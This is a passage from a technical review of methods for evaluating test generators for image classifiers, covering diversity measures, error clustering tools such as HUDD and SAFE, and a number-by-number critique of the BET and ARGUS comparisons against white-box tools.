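Coverage had a significant positive correlation in 18 of 210 cases, when chance alone would produce about five. This adds to earlier evidence against neuron coverage. Geometric diversity was three to five times as fast to calculate as surprise coverage. It rarely correlated with coverage, so the two seem to measure different things.

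However, geometric diversity was only modestly correlated with faults. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* (Aghababaeyan, 2024) lists correlations between 25% and 39%. Squaring these shows that geometric diversity accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in the samples' ranks by number of faults.

The comparison may also favour geometric diversity because that measure and the fault clusters both use VGG16 features. A sample spread widely across these features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. As a check, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those that two of the classifiers got right. Samples that covered more of these general clusters did not reach more fault clusters. This result makes such a bias less likely, but clustering the errors with a different feature extractor would be a more direct test.

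Two other features of the results call for caution:

- **The correlations are unusually consistent.** If the true correlation were 30%, independent sets of 60 samples would give results with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and roughly a third would not be significant. The 30 results for geometric diversity have a standard deviation of less than 4 points, and all are significant. The coverage results vary much more, from −30% to 36%. Overlap between the samples might explain some of the consistency, but the paper does not discuss it.
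- **In small samples, faults are nearly the same as errors.** The 12-layer network makes about 17 errors on 100 random images. If its 187 clusters were equally large, these errors would fall into about 16 of them. Geometric diversity should then correlate about as well with errors as with faults, but preliminary experiments found no significant correlation with errors. The difference matters more in samples of 1,000, where about 171 errors would fall into 112 clusters.

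The study used ordinary test images, so it does not show whether diversity or coverage would better guide a test generator. Its MNIST classifiers were also unusually weak, with accuracies of 87.85% and 84.5%. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make only about 100 errors on the test set, too few to form clusters like these.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues have since used geometric diversity to select test images, in a tool called DeepGD. *DiffGAN* makes diversity one of the two goals of a black-box generator, so that the search avoids redundant images. Evaluations of tools that aim for diversity should use a different measure from the one the tool optimises.

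### Grouping errors with heatmaps or image features

Grouping failing images by how the network reached each wrong answer might work better than grouping them by image features alone. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, a white-box tool based on this idea. HUDD works backwards from the network's output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. The results for one layer form a heatmap. HUDD measures the distances between the heatmaps of failing images, starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges similar clusters. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most compact clusters.

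*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a black-box alternative from the same research group. SAFE uses VGG16 to extract 512 features from each failing image, reduces them to 256, and then groups the images with DBSCAN, another density-based clustering algorithm. SAFE requires a record of which images failed, but no access to the network's internals.

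With both tools, people must diagnose the faults themselves by looking at a few images from each cluster. In one experiment, five images per cluster were enough. For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's head, one SAFE cluster contained faces with one eye hidden. For a network that classifies gaze, a cluster of eyes looking straight ahead showed that the developers had not defined a class for that direction.

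Attaoui and colleagues compared the tools on six networks, four of which used images from simulators. A simulator records the settings used to generate each image, such as the angle of the head or the direction of the light. If images in a cluster fail for the same reason, at least one setting should vary much less within the cluster than among all the errors. For example, if the variance of the head angle is 400 among all errors and 30 within a cluster, the reduction is 92.5%. The table gives the share of clusters in which at least one setting's variance was lower by 90% or more. Most SAFE figures are medians of ten runs, while HUDD ran only once per network because it was slow.

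| Network | SAFE: clusters | SAFE: share | HUDD: clusters | HUDD: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 25 | 100% | 16 | 93% |
| Open or closed eyes | 26 | 100% | 14 | 29% |
| Head direction | 24 | 90% | 17 | 82% |
| Facial landmarks | 64 | 90% | 71 | 85% |

SAFE did better than HUDD on all four networks at this threshold. At the 80% threshold, however, HUDD did better for head direction, by 100% to 92%. Attaoui and colleagues treat this as no significant difference because the *p*-value was 0.99, but they tested only whether SAFE was better. A *p*-value that high in a one-sided test suggests that HUDD was better.

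SAFE's largest advantage, on open and closed eyes, may come partly from having nearly twice as many clusters. Smaller clusters tend to contain more similar images, and when there are many simulator settings, one may vary little within a small cluster by chance. The settings also describe what is in the image, which suits a tool that groups images by appearance. They do not show which parts of the image the network used, which HUDD's heatmaps are meant to capture.

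Attaoui and colleagues also used the clusters to choose new training images. They report that SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35% and generally did better than HUDD, while using less time and memory. White-box access therefore gave no clear advantage in grouping errors. A tester can use the same black-box clustering for every generator, including white-box ones.

### When the number of clusters depends on the settings

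The number of clusters depends partly on the tester's choices. In the comparison of tools X and Y, ten of Tool Y's clusters have only eight images each. If the tester raises the minimum cluster size from five to ten, their images count as noise. Tool Y then has two clusters and Tool X still has four, so the ranking reverses. Attaoui and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten images of eyes in an unusual position form a cluster if the minimum is ten or less and count as noise otherwise.

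The best evidence that clusters of failures match distinct causes comes from *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023). The study created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a wrongly configured camera, and tried 99 combinations of features and clustering methods. With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results held even for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. The top combination took features from a pre-trained network, reduced their dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN, much like the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

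Well-chosen settings can therefore recover real causes, at least when the causes are visible. This is harder with test generators, because faint pixel changes may barely affect VGG16's features, and failing images from one seed could form a cluster simply because they all look like that seed. The number of clusters would then partly reflect the number of seeds. Giving every tool the same seeds makes the comparison fairer but does not make the clusters match distinct faults any better.

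The tester should choose the clustering settings before seeing how they affect the tools' ranking, then repeat the analysis with another feature extractor and several minimum cluster sizes. A ranking that stays the same across these analyses is much more convincing than one that depends on a single setting. Looking at five images from each cluster can also reveal whether they point to a plausible weakness in the classifier or merely come from the same seed.

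### When a new label is not a new fault

Label diversity avoids these settings, but its maximum score is low on datasets with few classes. From one MNIST seed, a tool can reach at most nine wrong labels, so two tools that reach all nine get the same score even if one has found many more kinds of weakness. On ImageNet the maximum is 999, so this limit matters much less.

A more serious problem is that a tool can score well by changing what the image shows. If it turns a 4 into clear examples of the other nine digits and the classifier labels them all correctly, the tool gets a perfect label diversity of 9 without finding any errors. Geometric diversity and clustering have the same problem, since nine different digits look less alike than nine versions of a 4. Meaningless images can also raise geometric diversity, because they may resemble nothing else in the set.

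The remedy is to measure diversity only among errors that people have confirmed. The tester can then count the distinct pairs of human label and predicted label. For example, a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9 and a 7 that it labels as a 1 count as two pairs.

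## Two head-to-head comparisons checked number by number

Two papers test a black-box generator against several white-box tools, and both report that the black-box generator found more errors. BET (2022) alters patches of pixels, and ARGUS (2025) mixes a seed image with images from other classes in a latent space. Neither team asked people to confirm the errors, so the totals are counts of wrong or changed labels. Both papers print detailed tables, and simple arithmetic on them shows how far to trust each comparison.

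### BET against the white-box tools

Wang and colleagues tested two classifiers on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images). They drew 5,000 correctly classified images from each dataset as seeds. Each tool could make up to 30,000 queries per seed, or 150 million per classifier, and could change each pixel value by at most 13 levels out of 255.

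The white-box tools were ADAPT, DeepXplore and two versions of DLFuzz, DLFuzz-Best and DLFuzz-RR. Their code came from kupl's *ADAPT*, the open-source framework for Lee and colleagues' method. The "DeepXplore" in this comparison is therefore probably DeepXplore's neuron rule without its search for disagreements, as in Lee and colleagues' own experiments.

The table gives the average number of errors per seed. The last column compares BET with the best white-box tool in the same row.

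| Classifier | BET | ADAPT | DLFuzz-Best | DLFuzz-RR | DeepXplore | BET's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 16,264 | 13,131 | 12,144 | 11,428 | 10,783 | 24% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 14,272 | 11,681 | 11,532 | 11,739 | 8,804 | 22% |
| VGG16 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 8,843 | 6,546 | 4,897 | 4,697 | 3,542 | 35% |
| ResNet56 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 9,016 | 8,438 | 6,868 | 5,433 | 4,983 | 7% |
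| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 7,060 | 3,155 | 143 | 1,032 | 209 | 124% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 7,467 | 5,410 | 525 | 1,199 | 2,116 | 38% |

BET comes first in every row, but it finds more than twice as many errors as the best white-box tool only on VGG19. Its success rate was 100% on all six classifiers. ADAPT's ranged from 93.2% to 100%, while DLFuzz-Best's was only 36.6% on ResNet50 and DeepXplore's was only 40.2% on VGG19.

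BET also reached at least as many different wrong labels per seed as any other tool. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10 it reached all nine, against 8.3 for ADAPT, and on ResNet18 the two tied at 8.9. The gap was much wider on ImageNet, at 49.8 against 27.1 on VGG19 and 34.7 against 3.8 on ResNet50. This measure suits BET's design, because on the larger datasets Wang and colleagues gave BET a list of 50 target labels per seed and split the queries equally among them. The white-box tools choose neurons to activate and have no such list.

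### How the counting affects BET's lead

The budget limits queries, or inferences for the white-box tools, but not backward passes. Counting backward passes as well would lower the white-box totals and widen BET's lead, so their omission cannot explain the lead.

Pursuing coverage, by contrast, works against the white-box tools. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the result, since high coverage does not guarantee more errors. They add that DeepXplore's coverage measure rewards high activations and may neglect images that cause low ones. When Pei and colleagues switched off DeepXplore's coverage term, it found 12% to 16% more disagreements on MNIST. A handicap of that size would be enough to explain BET's 7% lead on ResNet56 and much of its lead on CIFAR-10, but not the result on VGG19.

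Near-copies also inflate the totals. On CIFAR-10, BET divides its 30,000 queries among nine wrong labels, or about 3,333 each. Once its best image for a target has the wrong label, each later query for that target changes one slice of an image that already fails, so most of the results will probably fail too. If all of them did, BET could reach its total of 16,264 on VGG16 by crossing each class boundary after about 1,526 queries, and the total would mainly measure how early it crosses them. A white-box tool that keeps altering a failing image has the same problem. The paper does not remove near-copies or cluster the errors, so we can't tell which tool benefits more.

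The paper does not report how much the results varied between runs. With 5,000 seeds, the averages should depend little on which images Wang and colleagues drew, so the ranking on these six networks is probably stable. That does not establish whether the ranking reflects different faults.

Wang and colleagues also compared BET with DiffChaser by counting disagreements between networks and their compressed copies. BET found more for all 12 pairs. With 8-bit copies, BET found 10,296 disagreements per seed on CIFAR-10's VGG16, while DiffChaser found 1,779. On ResNet18, BET found 7,136 per seed and DiffChaser found 6.7. Wang and colleagues describe BET's advantage in labels as 7 to 40 times, but the ratio is only about two for the two VGG16 pairs on CIFAR-10.

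### How many errors survive rounding

Wang and colleagues also measured how many of each tool's errors stopped working after rounding to whole brightness levels. BET, which works in whole levels, lost none. These are the losses for the other tools:

| Classifier | ADAPT | DLFuzz-Best | DLFuzz-RR | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 48.4% | 42.1% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 22.4% | 3.8% | 13.1% | 18.9% |
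| VGG16 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| ResNet56 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 91.7% | 84.2% | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 100.0% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 40.2% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 54.8% | 62.4% |

The paper does not make clear whether the main error counts include the images that later fail this check. If they do, rounding changes the comparison more than any other factor. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ADAPT would be left with 6,776 errors per seed and DLFuzz-Best with 7,031, so BET's lead over the best white-box tool would grow from 24% to 131%. For ResNet18, the lead would grow only from 22% to 29%. On Tiny-ImageNet, BET would find about 17 times as many errors that remain after rounding as the best white-box tool on VGG16, and about eight times as many on ResNet56.

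A tester can avoid most of this loss without giving up gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents a white-box attack that rounds each finished image to whole pixel levels. If rounding weakens the attack, a search over those levels, changing one pixel value at a time, can restore it. The paper's success rates count only rounded images. The white-box tools in the BET comparison apparently had no such step, so their losses reflect how they handle pixel values more than what information they can get from the network.

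The size of the losses is also surprising. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounding rarely affects a fast gradient sign attack that changes pixels by 10% of the brightness scale, but it matters for much smaller changes. BET caps the change to each pixel at about 5% of the scale. Rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by at most half a level, or 1/26 of that cap. For more than 90% of the errors to vanish, most of the images must have been only just past a class boundary, perhaps because the tools changed pixels by far less than the cap allowed.

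The ImageNet rows have a more serious problem, because all eight figures also appear in the same positions in the paper's table of success rates. For ADAPT on ResNet50, for example, the success rate and the rounding loss are both 94.0%. Success rate is a share of seeds and rounding loss should be a share of failing images, so there is no reason for them to match.

The paper does not explain why the ImageNet losses in its rounding table repeat the success rates. The two would match if the table gave the share of all seeds that lost all their errors and every ImageNet error had vanished. But the Tiny-ImageNet rows can't be shares of all seeds, because DeepXplore succeeded on 85.6% of seeds with ResNet56 and has a listed loss of 94.5%, and a tool cannot lose seeds on which it never succeeded. The ImageNet losses are therefore best left out of any comparison.

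Bu and colleagues found independent evidence of the problem in their study of rounding, where DeepXplore lost 57% of its successes on ImageNet. That figure counts seeds, so it is not directly comparable with a loss measured over thousands of images per seed.

### ARGUS and the choice of λ

The ARGUS comparison used only ten seeds from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with two classifiers for each dataset. ARGUS mixed each seed with 30,000 images from other classes, which for MNIST and CIFAR-10 meant about 3,333 from each of the nine other classes. The ImageNet experiment covered only the first 50 classes and used about 612 images from each of the other 49. The baselines were ADAPT, DLFuzz, DeepXplore and DiffChaser, each with 30,000 changes per seed. The reported results are averages over three repetitions.

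There are so few seeds that the overall error rate would rise by ten percentage points if a single seed went from never failing to always failing.

The main setting in ARGUS is λ, the other image's share of the mixture. The researchers tried three values:

| Classifier | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | Best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 23.48% | 32.24% | 45.56% | 18.81% (ADAPT) |
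| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 20.94% | 31.34% | 43.75% | 19.62% (ADAPT) |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 30.28% | 40.12% | 55.13% | 43.77% (ADAPT) |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 29.40% | 39.96% | 48.02% | 39.13% (DLFuzz) |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 38.13% | 46.24% | 61.37% | 14.92% (ADAPT) |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 36.55% | 49.23% | 62.84% | 18.03% (ADAPT) |

On CIFAR-10, ARGUS does not have the "clear advantages across all perturbation levels" that the paper claims. On VGG16, it ranks behind all three white-box tools at λ = 0.1 and behind ADAPT at λ = 0.2. On ResNet18, it leads DLFuzz by only 0.83 points at λ = 0.2, and its error rate fell to 36.94%, below both ADAPT and DLFuzz, when the researchers removed the two discriminators that keep its images realistic.

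Label diversity follows the same pattern. On VGG16, ARGUS reached 4.1 wrong labels per seed at λ = 0.1 and 8.8 at λ = 0.3, compared with 8.1 for ADAPT.

Raising λ also makes an image more likely to stop showing its seed's class. At λ = 0.3 on VGG16, ARGUS's lead over ADAPT would disappear if 21% of ARGUS's failing images no longer showed their seed's class and all of ADAPT's still did. That share is modest for a latent-space tool, since 42% of SINVAD's valid MNIST images no longer showed their seed's class in Riccio and Tonella's study. On VGG19, the share would have to reach 76%.

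DiffChaser's error rates were between 1.30% and 10.93%, but this is a weak test of the tool. DiffChaser searched for images on which a network and its 8-bit copy disagree, and the researchers then ran those images on the original network alone. An image that only the copy misclassified would count as a failure.

### Baseline figures that match BET's

The ARGUS paper says that its white-box results came from running the code in the ADAPT repository. It could not include BET because BET's code was not public. Yet many of its baseline figures agree with those that Wang and colleagues had published three years earlier. BET's tables give errors per seed out of 30,000 queries, so dividing them by 30,000 gives error rates:

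| Classifier and tool | Errors per seed in the BET paper | Divided by 30,000 | Error rate in the ARGUS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ADAPT | 13,131.4 | 43.771% | 43.77% |
| VGG16, DLFuzz-RR | 11,427.8 | 38.093% | 38.09% |
| VGG16, DeepXplore | 10,782.6 | 35.942% | 35.94% |
| ResNet18, ADAPT | 11,681.3 | 38.938% | 38.93% |
| ResNet18, DLFuzz-RR | 11,738.8 | 39.129% | 39.13% |
| ResNet18, DeepXplore | 8,804.2 | 29.347% | 29.34% |

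All six white-box rates for CIFAR-10 agree to within 0.01 percentage points between the two papers. ADAPT's rate on the ImageNet ResNet50 is 18.03% in both.

Separate experiments should not agree this closely. Wang and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 networks and averaged over 5,000 seeds, while the ARGUS researchers fine-tuned pre-trained networks and used ten. If a new experiment were equally likely to produce any result within a range of ten percentage points, each rate would have about a one in 500 chance of landing within 0.01 points of the earlier figure, yet all six did.

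The success rates for ImageNet agree as well:

| Tool | VGG19, both papers | ResNet50, both papers |
|---|---|---|
| DiffChaser | 43.5% | 72.4% |
| ADAPT | 100% | 94% |
| DLFuzz (DLFuzz-RR in the BET paper) | 92.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepXplore | 40.2% | 62.4% |

All of these eight figures except ADAPT's 100% are impossible under the design that the ARGUS paper describes. One run of ten seeds can only give a success rate that is a multiple of 10%. Averaging three runs gives 30 outcomes, so the possible values are multiples of 3.33%. The nearest possible value to 43.5% is 13 out of 30, or 43.3%. With BET's 5,000 seeds, 43.5% is possible because it equals 2,175 seeds.

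Some of the figures do not match. The ARGUS paper reports an error rate of 14.92% for ADAPT on VGG19, where the count in the BET paper implies 10.52%, and 10.30% for DeepXplore, where the count implies 0.70%. The label counts also differ. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the ARGUS paper's error rate for DLFuzz matches the one Wang and colleagues report for DLFuzz-RR, but its success rate of 96% matches the one they report for DLFuzz-Best. The ARGUS paper's MNIST results have no counterpart in the BET paper.

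DiffChaser's error rates also differ between the two papers, and two of the rates in the ARGUS paper are 100 times BET's after rounding. BET's counts imply 0.0223% on ResNet18 and 0.052% on VGG19, while the ARGUS paper gives 2.23% and 5.20%.

The image-similarity figures are also hard to reconcile with the error rates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no image made under BET's cap can have a mean squared error (MSE) above (13/255)², or 0.0026. The ARGUS paper reports an average MSE for ADAPT's images of 0.0210 on VGG16 and 0.0927 on ResNet18, so those images must have exceeded the cap. Looser limits normally let a tool find more errors, yet ADAPT's error rates are the same as those Wang and colleagues measured with the cap in force.

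ARGUS had no such cap either. Even at λ = 0.1, its average MSE on VGG16 was 0.0035. If the baseline rates come from BET's experiments, the tools in the CIFAR-10 comparison ran on different networks, from different seeds and under different limits.

### LATTE's results match ARGUS's

The same researchers later evaluated LATTE with a stronger design, using 100 seeds and ten repetitions. But they compared it only with other latent-space tools, not with the white-box tools or DiffChaser, and their paper does not mention ARGUS or explain its baseline figures.

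A count of 5,513 failures per seed also matches an error rate of 55.13%, because Duan and colleagues generated 10,000 images per seed with LATTE.

| Classifier | ARGUS error rate at λ = 0.3 | LATTE failure count |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 45.56% | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 | 43.75% | 2,875 |
| VGG16 | 55.13% | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 | 48.02% | 4,802 |
| VGG19 | 61.37% | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 | 62.84% | 6,284 |

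The last four rows agree to the final digit. LeNet-5 does not match, but the LATTE paper's other count for it, "over 4,300", would fit 43.75%. The agreement supports reading LATTE's counts as averages per seed.

Similar methods could reasonably give similar results, but not identical ones. The two tools have different training objectives, and the ImageNet tests covered 50 classes for ARGUS and all 1,000 for LATTE. LATTE's counts on these four networks had standard deviations of about 140 to 220 between runs, so the average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 45 to 70. Even if both tools had the same true error rate, the chance of an exact match would be below 1% for each network.

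The arithmetic does not show how the matches arose, and neither paper explains them. Because of these matches, we cannot treat the CIFAR-10 rows in the ARGUS paper as a second, independent measurement of the white-box tools, or LATTE's counts as independent confirmation of ARGUS's. Rerunning all the tools and publishing the logs, including the label of every generated image, would resolve the doubt about these results.

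### Controls missing from the ARGUS comparison

The ARGUS paper does not report results for λ = 0, which would show how many labels change through encoding and decoding alone.

The omission could matter a lot because there are only ten seeds. At λ = 0, all 30,000 images from a seed would be identical, so they would all pass or all fail. Three badly reconstructed seeds would give an error rate of 30%, about the same as ARGUS scored on VGG16 at λ = 0.1. At a small λ, the same failures could recur many times, because the quantiser can move a weak mixture back to the seed's own codes. ARGUS trains with a fixed λ, so the model for each setting would need its own control run.

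The paper also lacks a human check of the label, which its survey did not cover. In the survey, ten students compared 140 generated images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the originals. They ranked the seven versions of each original from most to least similar and rated each one from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). ARGUS did best at λ = 0.1, and its average rating was still above 3 at λ = 0.3, while the baselines mostly averaged below 2.

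These ratings are somewhat reassuring, since people would presumably give a low score to a 4 that had become a 9. But nobody asked them which class the image showed. The sample was also small, with one image per tool for each original, and the paper does not say that all these images had caused errors.

In both the survey and the automatic measures, MSE and the structural similarity index (SSIM), realism means similarity to the seed. The results therefore support only the conclusion that ARGUS's images resembled their seeds more than the baseline images did. That difference also depends on how much each tool could change an image, and ADAPT's large MSE values suggest that it could make far larger changes than BET's cap would have allowed.

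BET has no reconstruction step, so it does not need the first control. Its cap also makes a change of class less likely, but Wang and colleagues did not ask people to check any images.

### What a retraining gain says about faults

Both papers add some of their generated images to the training set, train the classifier a little longer and report higher accuracy on ordinary test images. If the images exposed real faults, training on them should improve the classifier.

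Wang and colleagues added 500 of BET's error-inducing images, made from training images, to the training set and trained for five more epochs, or passes through the set. As a control, they trained for five more epochs on the original training set alone. The ARGUS researchers added 1,000 generated images and trained for ten more epochs. For their control, they moved 1,000 real images from the test set to the training set.

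| Tool and classifier | Accuracy before | With generated images | Control | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BET, VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 83.26% | 85.58% | 83.43% | 2.15 points |
| BET, ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 85.34% | 87.03% | 84.78% | 2.25 points |
| BET, VGG16 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 51.37% | 54.41% | 51.94% | 2.47 points |
| BET, ResNet56 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 46.42% | 47.88% | 45.48% | 2.40 points |
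| ARGUS at λ = 0.3, LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 98.12% | 99.18% | 98.21% | 0.97 points |
| ARGUS at λ = 0.3, ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 85.24% | 88.02% | 85.72% | 2.30 points |
| ARGUS at λ = 0.3, ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 75.52% | 76.47% | 75.79% | 0.68 points |

The generated images beat the control every time. A gain of 2.15 points on CIFAR-10 means 215 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images, which is a lot for 500 extra images in a training set of 50,000. Neither paper shows how much these gains vary when training is repeated. BET's gains were also much smaller in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top five. On Tiny-ImageNet, they were only 0.53 and 0.28 points above the control.

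The controls rule out different explanations. BET's control shows that extra training time was not responsible, but the control network was not trained on any new images. ARGUS's control accounts for the effect of new images, and uses real ones. However, it removes 1,000 images from the test set, and the paper does not make clear whether the other networks were tested on the same reduced set.

Neither control shows that the errors caused the improvement. Altered images often help a classifier even when they expose no fault, which is why developers routinely train on flipped or cropped copies. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by adding 500 BET images that the classifier still labelled correctly. If those also raised accuracy by two points, the benefit would come from the alterations in general.

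The ARGUS results give some reason to suspect this. On LeNet-5, λ = 0.2 produced far fewer errors than λ = 0.3 but improved accuracy more (to 99.28% rather than 99.18%). The paper also calls everything ARGUS generates "adversarial samples", so the 1,000 training images may include some that the classifier got right.

In the BET paper, Wang and colleagues distinguish testing from adversarial attacks partly on the grounds that training on adversarial examples harms ordinary accuracy, while training on BET's images improves it. But BET's images also contain small pixel changes that cause wrong labels, and the paper does not explain why training on them should have the opposite effect. The small number of added images may be part of the reason.

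The source of the seeds also affects the gain in accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used test images as seeds for the 500 images instead, VGG16's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet rose by 6 points rather than 3. They acknowledge that this may be unfair, since the network is trained on altered copies of the images it is then tested on.

Accuracy on ordinary images only indirectly measures whether a fault is gone. A network could gain two points of accuracy on photographs and still fail on every image to which BET adds a faint patch. A more direct test would retrain on some of the failing images and check the rest, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with their fault clusters. Neither the BET paper nor the ARGUS paper reports such a test.

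## Separating the effect of access from the effect of the search method

The ARGUS comparison would not show how much access to the classifier's internals helps, even if all its figures were sound. ARGUS makes its images with a generative model, while the white-box tools in the comparison edit pixels, so the gap could be due to the difference in access or the difference in how the images are made. Other studies have the same problem. For example, Riccio and Tonella tested five tools, and the only two that edit pixels are the two they list as purely white-box.

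The table uses each study's own access labels, although some of these are unreliable.

| Comparison | What the white-box tools change | What the black-box tools change |
|---|---|---|
| BET | Pixels | Pixels |
| DAEGEN | Pixels | Pixels |
| ARGUS | Pixels | Latent vectors (ARGUS) or pixels (DiffChaser) |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | Pixels | Pixels, through a generator network (AdvGAN), or latent vectors (SINVAD) |
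| Riccio and Tonella | Pixels | Latent vectors, a generator's activations or a digit's curves |
| BayesWarp | Pixels | No black-box tools |
| LATTE | No white-box tools | Latent vectors |

In the BET and DAEGEN comparisons, the black-box and white-box tools all edit pixels, but they search for different things. The white-box tools search for inputs that activate neurons, while BET and DAEGEN use only the classifiers' outputs.

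### A design with four searches

A tester could separate these effects by running four searches on the same classifier. Two would search among pixels, one with gradients and one with outputs only, and the other two would do the same in a latent space. All four should have the same budget of passes and the same objective, such as reducing the margin:

*m*(*x*) = score for the seed's class − highest score for any other class

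DeepJanus uses the same quantity. The predicted label changes when it falls below zero.

Existing tools cover all four combinations, but none of the comparisons above runs all four with one objective and one budget:

| | Gradients | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | DeepXplore, DLFuzz | BET, DAEGEN |
| Latent space | Feature Perturbations | SINVAD, Mimicry |

ARGUS and LATTE fit neither column because they ignore the classifier's outputs while generating images. They could serve as baselines for the latent-space searches.

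A gradient search in latent space works backwards through the classifier and then the decoder. If the matrix *J* records how much each pixel changes with each latent number, then:

∇*m*(latent) = *J*ᵀ ∇*m*(pixels)

The tester has the decoder and can compute *J* without any access to the classifier. Only the pixel gradient requires white-box access.

Gradients probably matter less in latent space, because there are fewer numbers to adjust. Estimating a gradient one value at a time takes 784 extra queries for an MNIST digit, but only 400 in SINVAD's latent space. For a colour photograph, a latent vector of 512 numbers would cut the number of extra queries from 150,528 to 512. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes black-box attacks that already search an autoencoder's latent space to save queries.

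These invented numbers of confirmed errors show why the tester needs all four searches:

| | Gradients | Outputs only | Benefit of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Latent space | 240 | 200 | 40 |

The benefit of gradients is 200 in the pixel search and 40 in the latent search, but a study that compared only the pixel search with gradients and the latent search without them would find a difference of 100.

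White-box access includes all the information a black-box tool uses, so a tester with full access could also run a black-box tool such as BET. If a black-box tool wins a fair comparison, the white-box tool must have lost because of how it used its access, either by making poor use of the extra information or by using too much of its budget to obtain it.

### DAEGEN's results against both kinds of tool

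DAEGEN changes one randomly chosen pixel to a random value and submits the image to two classifiers. It keeps the change if this score rises:

|*f*₁(*x*′) − *f*₂(*x*′)| − *c* · ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂

The first part measures how far the two classifiers' outputs differ, and the second penalises distance from the seed. The weight *c* sets the size of the penalty. DAEGEN could make up to 50,000 queries per seed, or about 64 for every pixel of an MNIST digit, and stopped at its first success. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* gives these averages for three MNIST classifiers:

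| Tool and type of change | Success rate | L2 distance from seed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 73.2% | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepXplore, covered patch | 83.1% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepXplore, small squares | 62.4% | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| DLFuzz | 91.8% | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| DAEGEN | 100% | 6.7 | 0.4 |

DAEGEN was the fastest tool and the only one that always succeeded, but it could change any pixel to any value, while DeepXplore was limited to imitating lighting, a covered patch or specks of dirt. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 6.7 is equivalent to turning about 45 black pixels white, and DLFuzz's distance is equivalent to turning about seven white. The definition of success also differed, since DLFuzz succeeded when one classifier changed its label and DAEGEN succeeded when two classifiers disagreed.

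In DeepXplore's own results, the success rate depended heavily on which changes to the images were permitted. It varied by 21 percentage points across the three rows, even though access was the same in all of them. On road pictures, where the networks predict a steering angle instead of a class, the success rate ranged from 7% to 93%.

The same paper compares DAEGEN with two black-box attacks, Simba and Tremba, on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers. (The results table is labelled MNIST, but the text describes ImageNet.) With a limit of 10,000 queries, DAEGEN succeeded in 99.2% of cases, Tremba in 76.9% and Simba in 73.1%. DAEGEN used more queries on average, 950 against 424 for Tremba and 559 for Simba. Black-box tools can therefore differ from each other as much as from white-box tools. But only DAEGEN searched for disagreements directly, so the comparison favoured it.

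### SINVAD with internal and external guidance

SINVAD nearly provides part of the four-search design. Kang and colleagues ran the same search in pixel space and in latent space, with the same white-box objective of reaching a chosen level of surprise. The search added a random amount to one pixel or latent value at a time and kept the change if it brought the surprise closer to the target.

Both versions reached a similar level of surprise. The published pixel image has no overall structure, while the latent-space image looks like a digit. This is evidence that the representation affects the result even when access stays the same, but Kang and colleagues show only example images and report no counts. The test also favoured latent space because both searches started from random numbers. Random pixels look like static, while a decoder usually turns random latent numbers into something like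 a digit. Most pixel tools avoid this problem by starting from a real image.

SINVAD's output-guided search differs from its surprise-guided search in both aim (finding a new label close to a seed) and method (a genetic algorithm). When Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons on their second dataset, the scores varied by 0.785 for images from the output-guided search and 0.020 for ordinary images. They did not apply this measure to the surprise-guided images or count errors from both searches, so their results do not show which kind of guidance is better.

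To measure the effect of access, SINVAD would have to run the same genetic algorithm twice from the same seeds, once with outputs and once with activations, and count confirmed errors both times.

### BayesWarp and LATTE were not compared across the divide

Evaluations of the newest tools do not fill this gap. Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp only with other white-box tools, and LATTE only with black-box baselines that search latent spaces.

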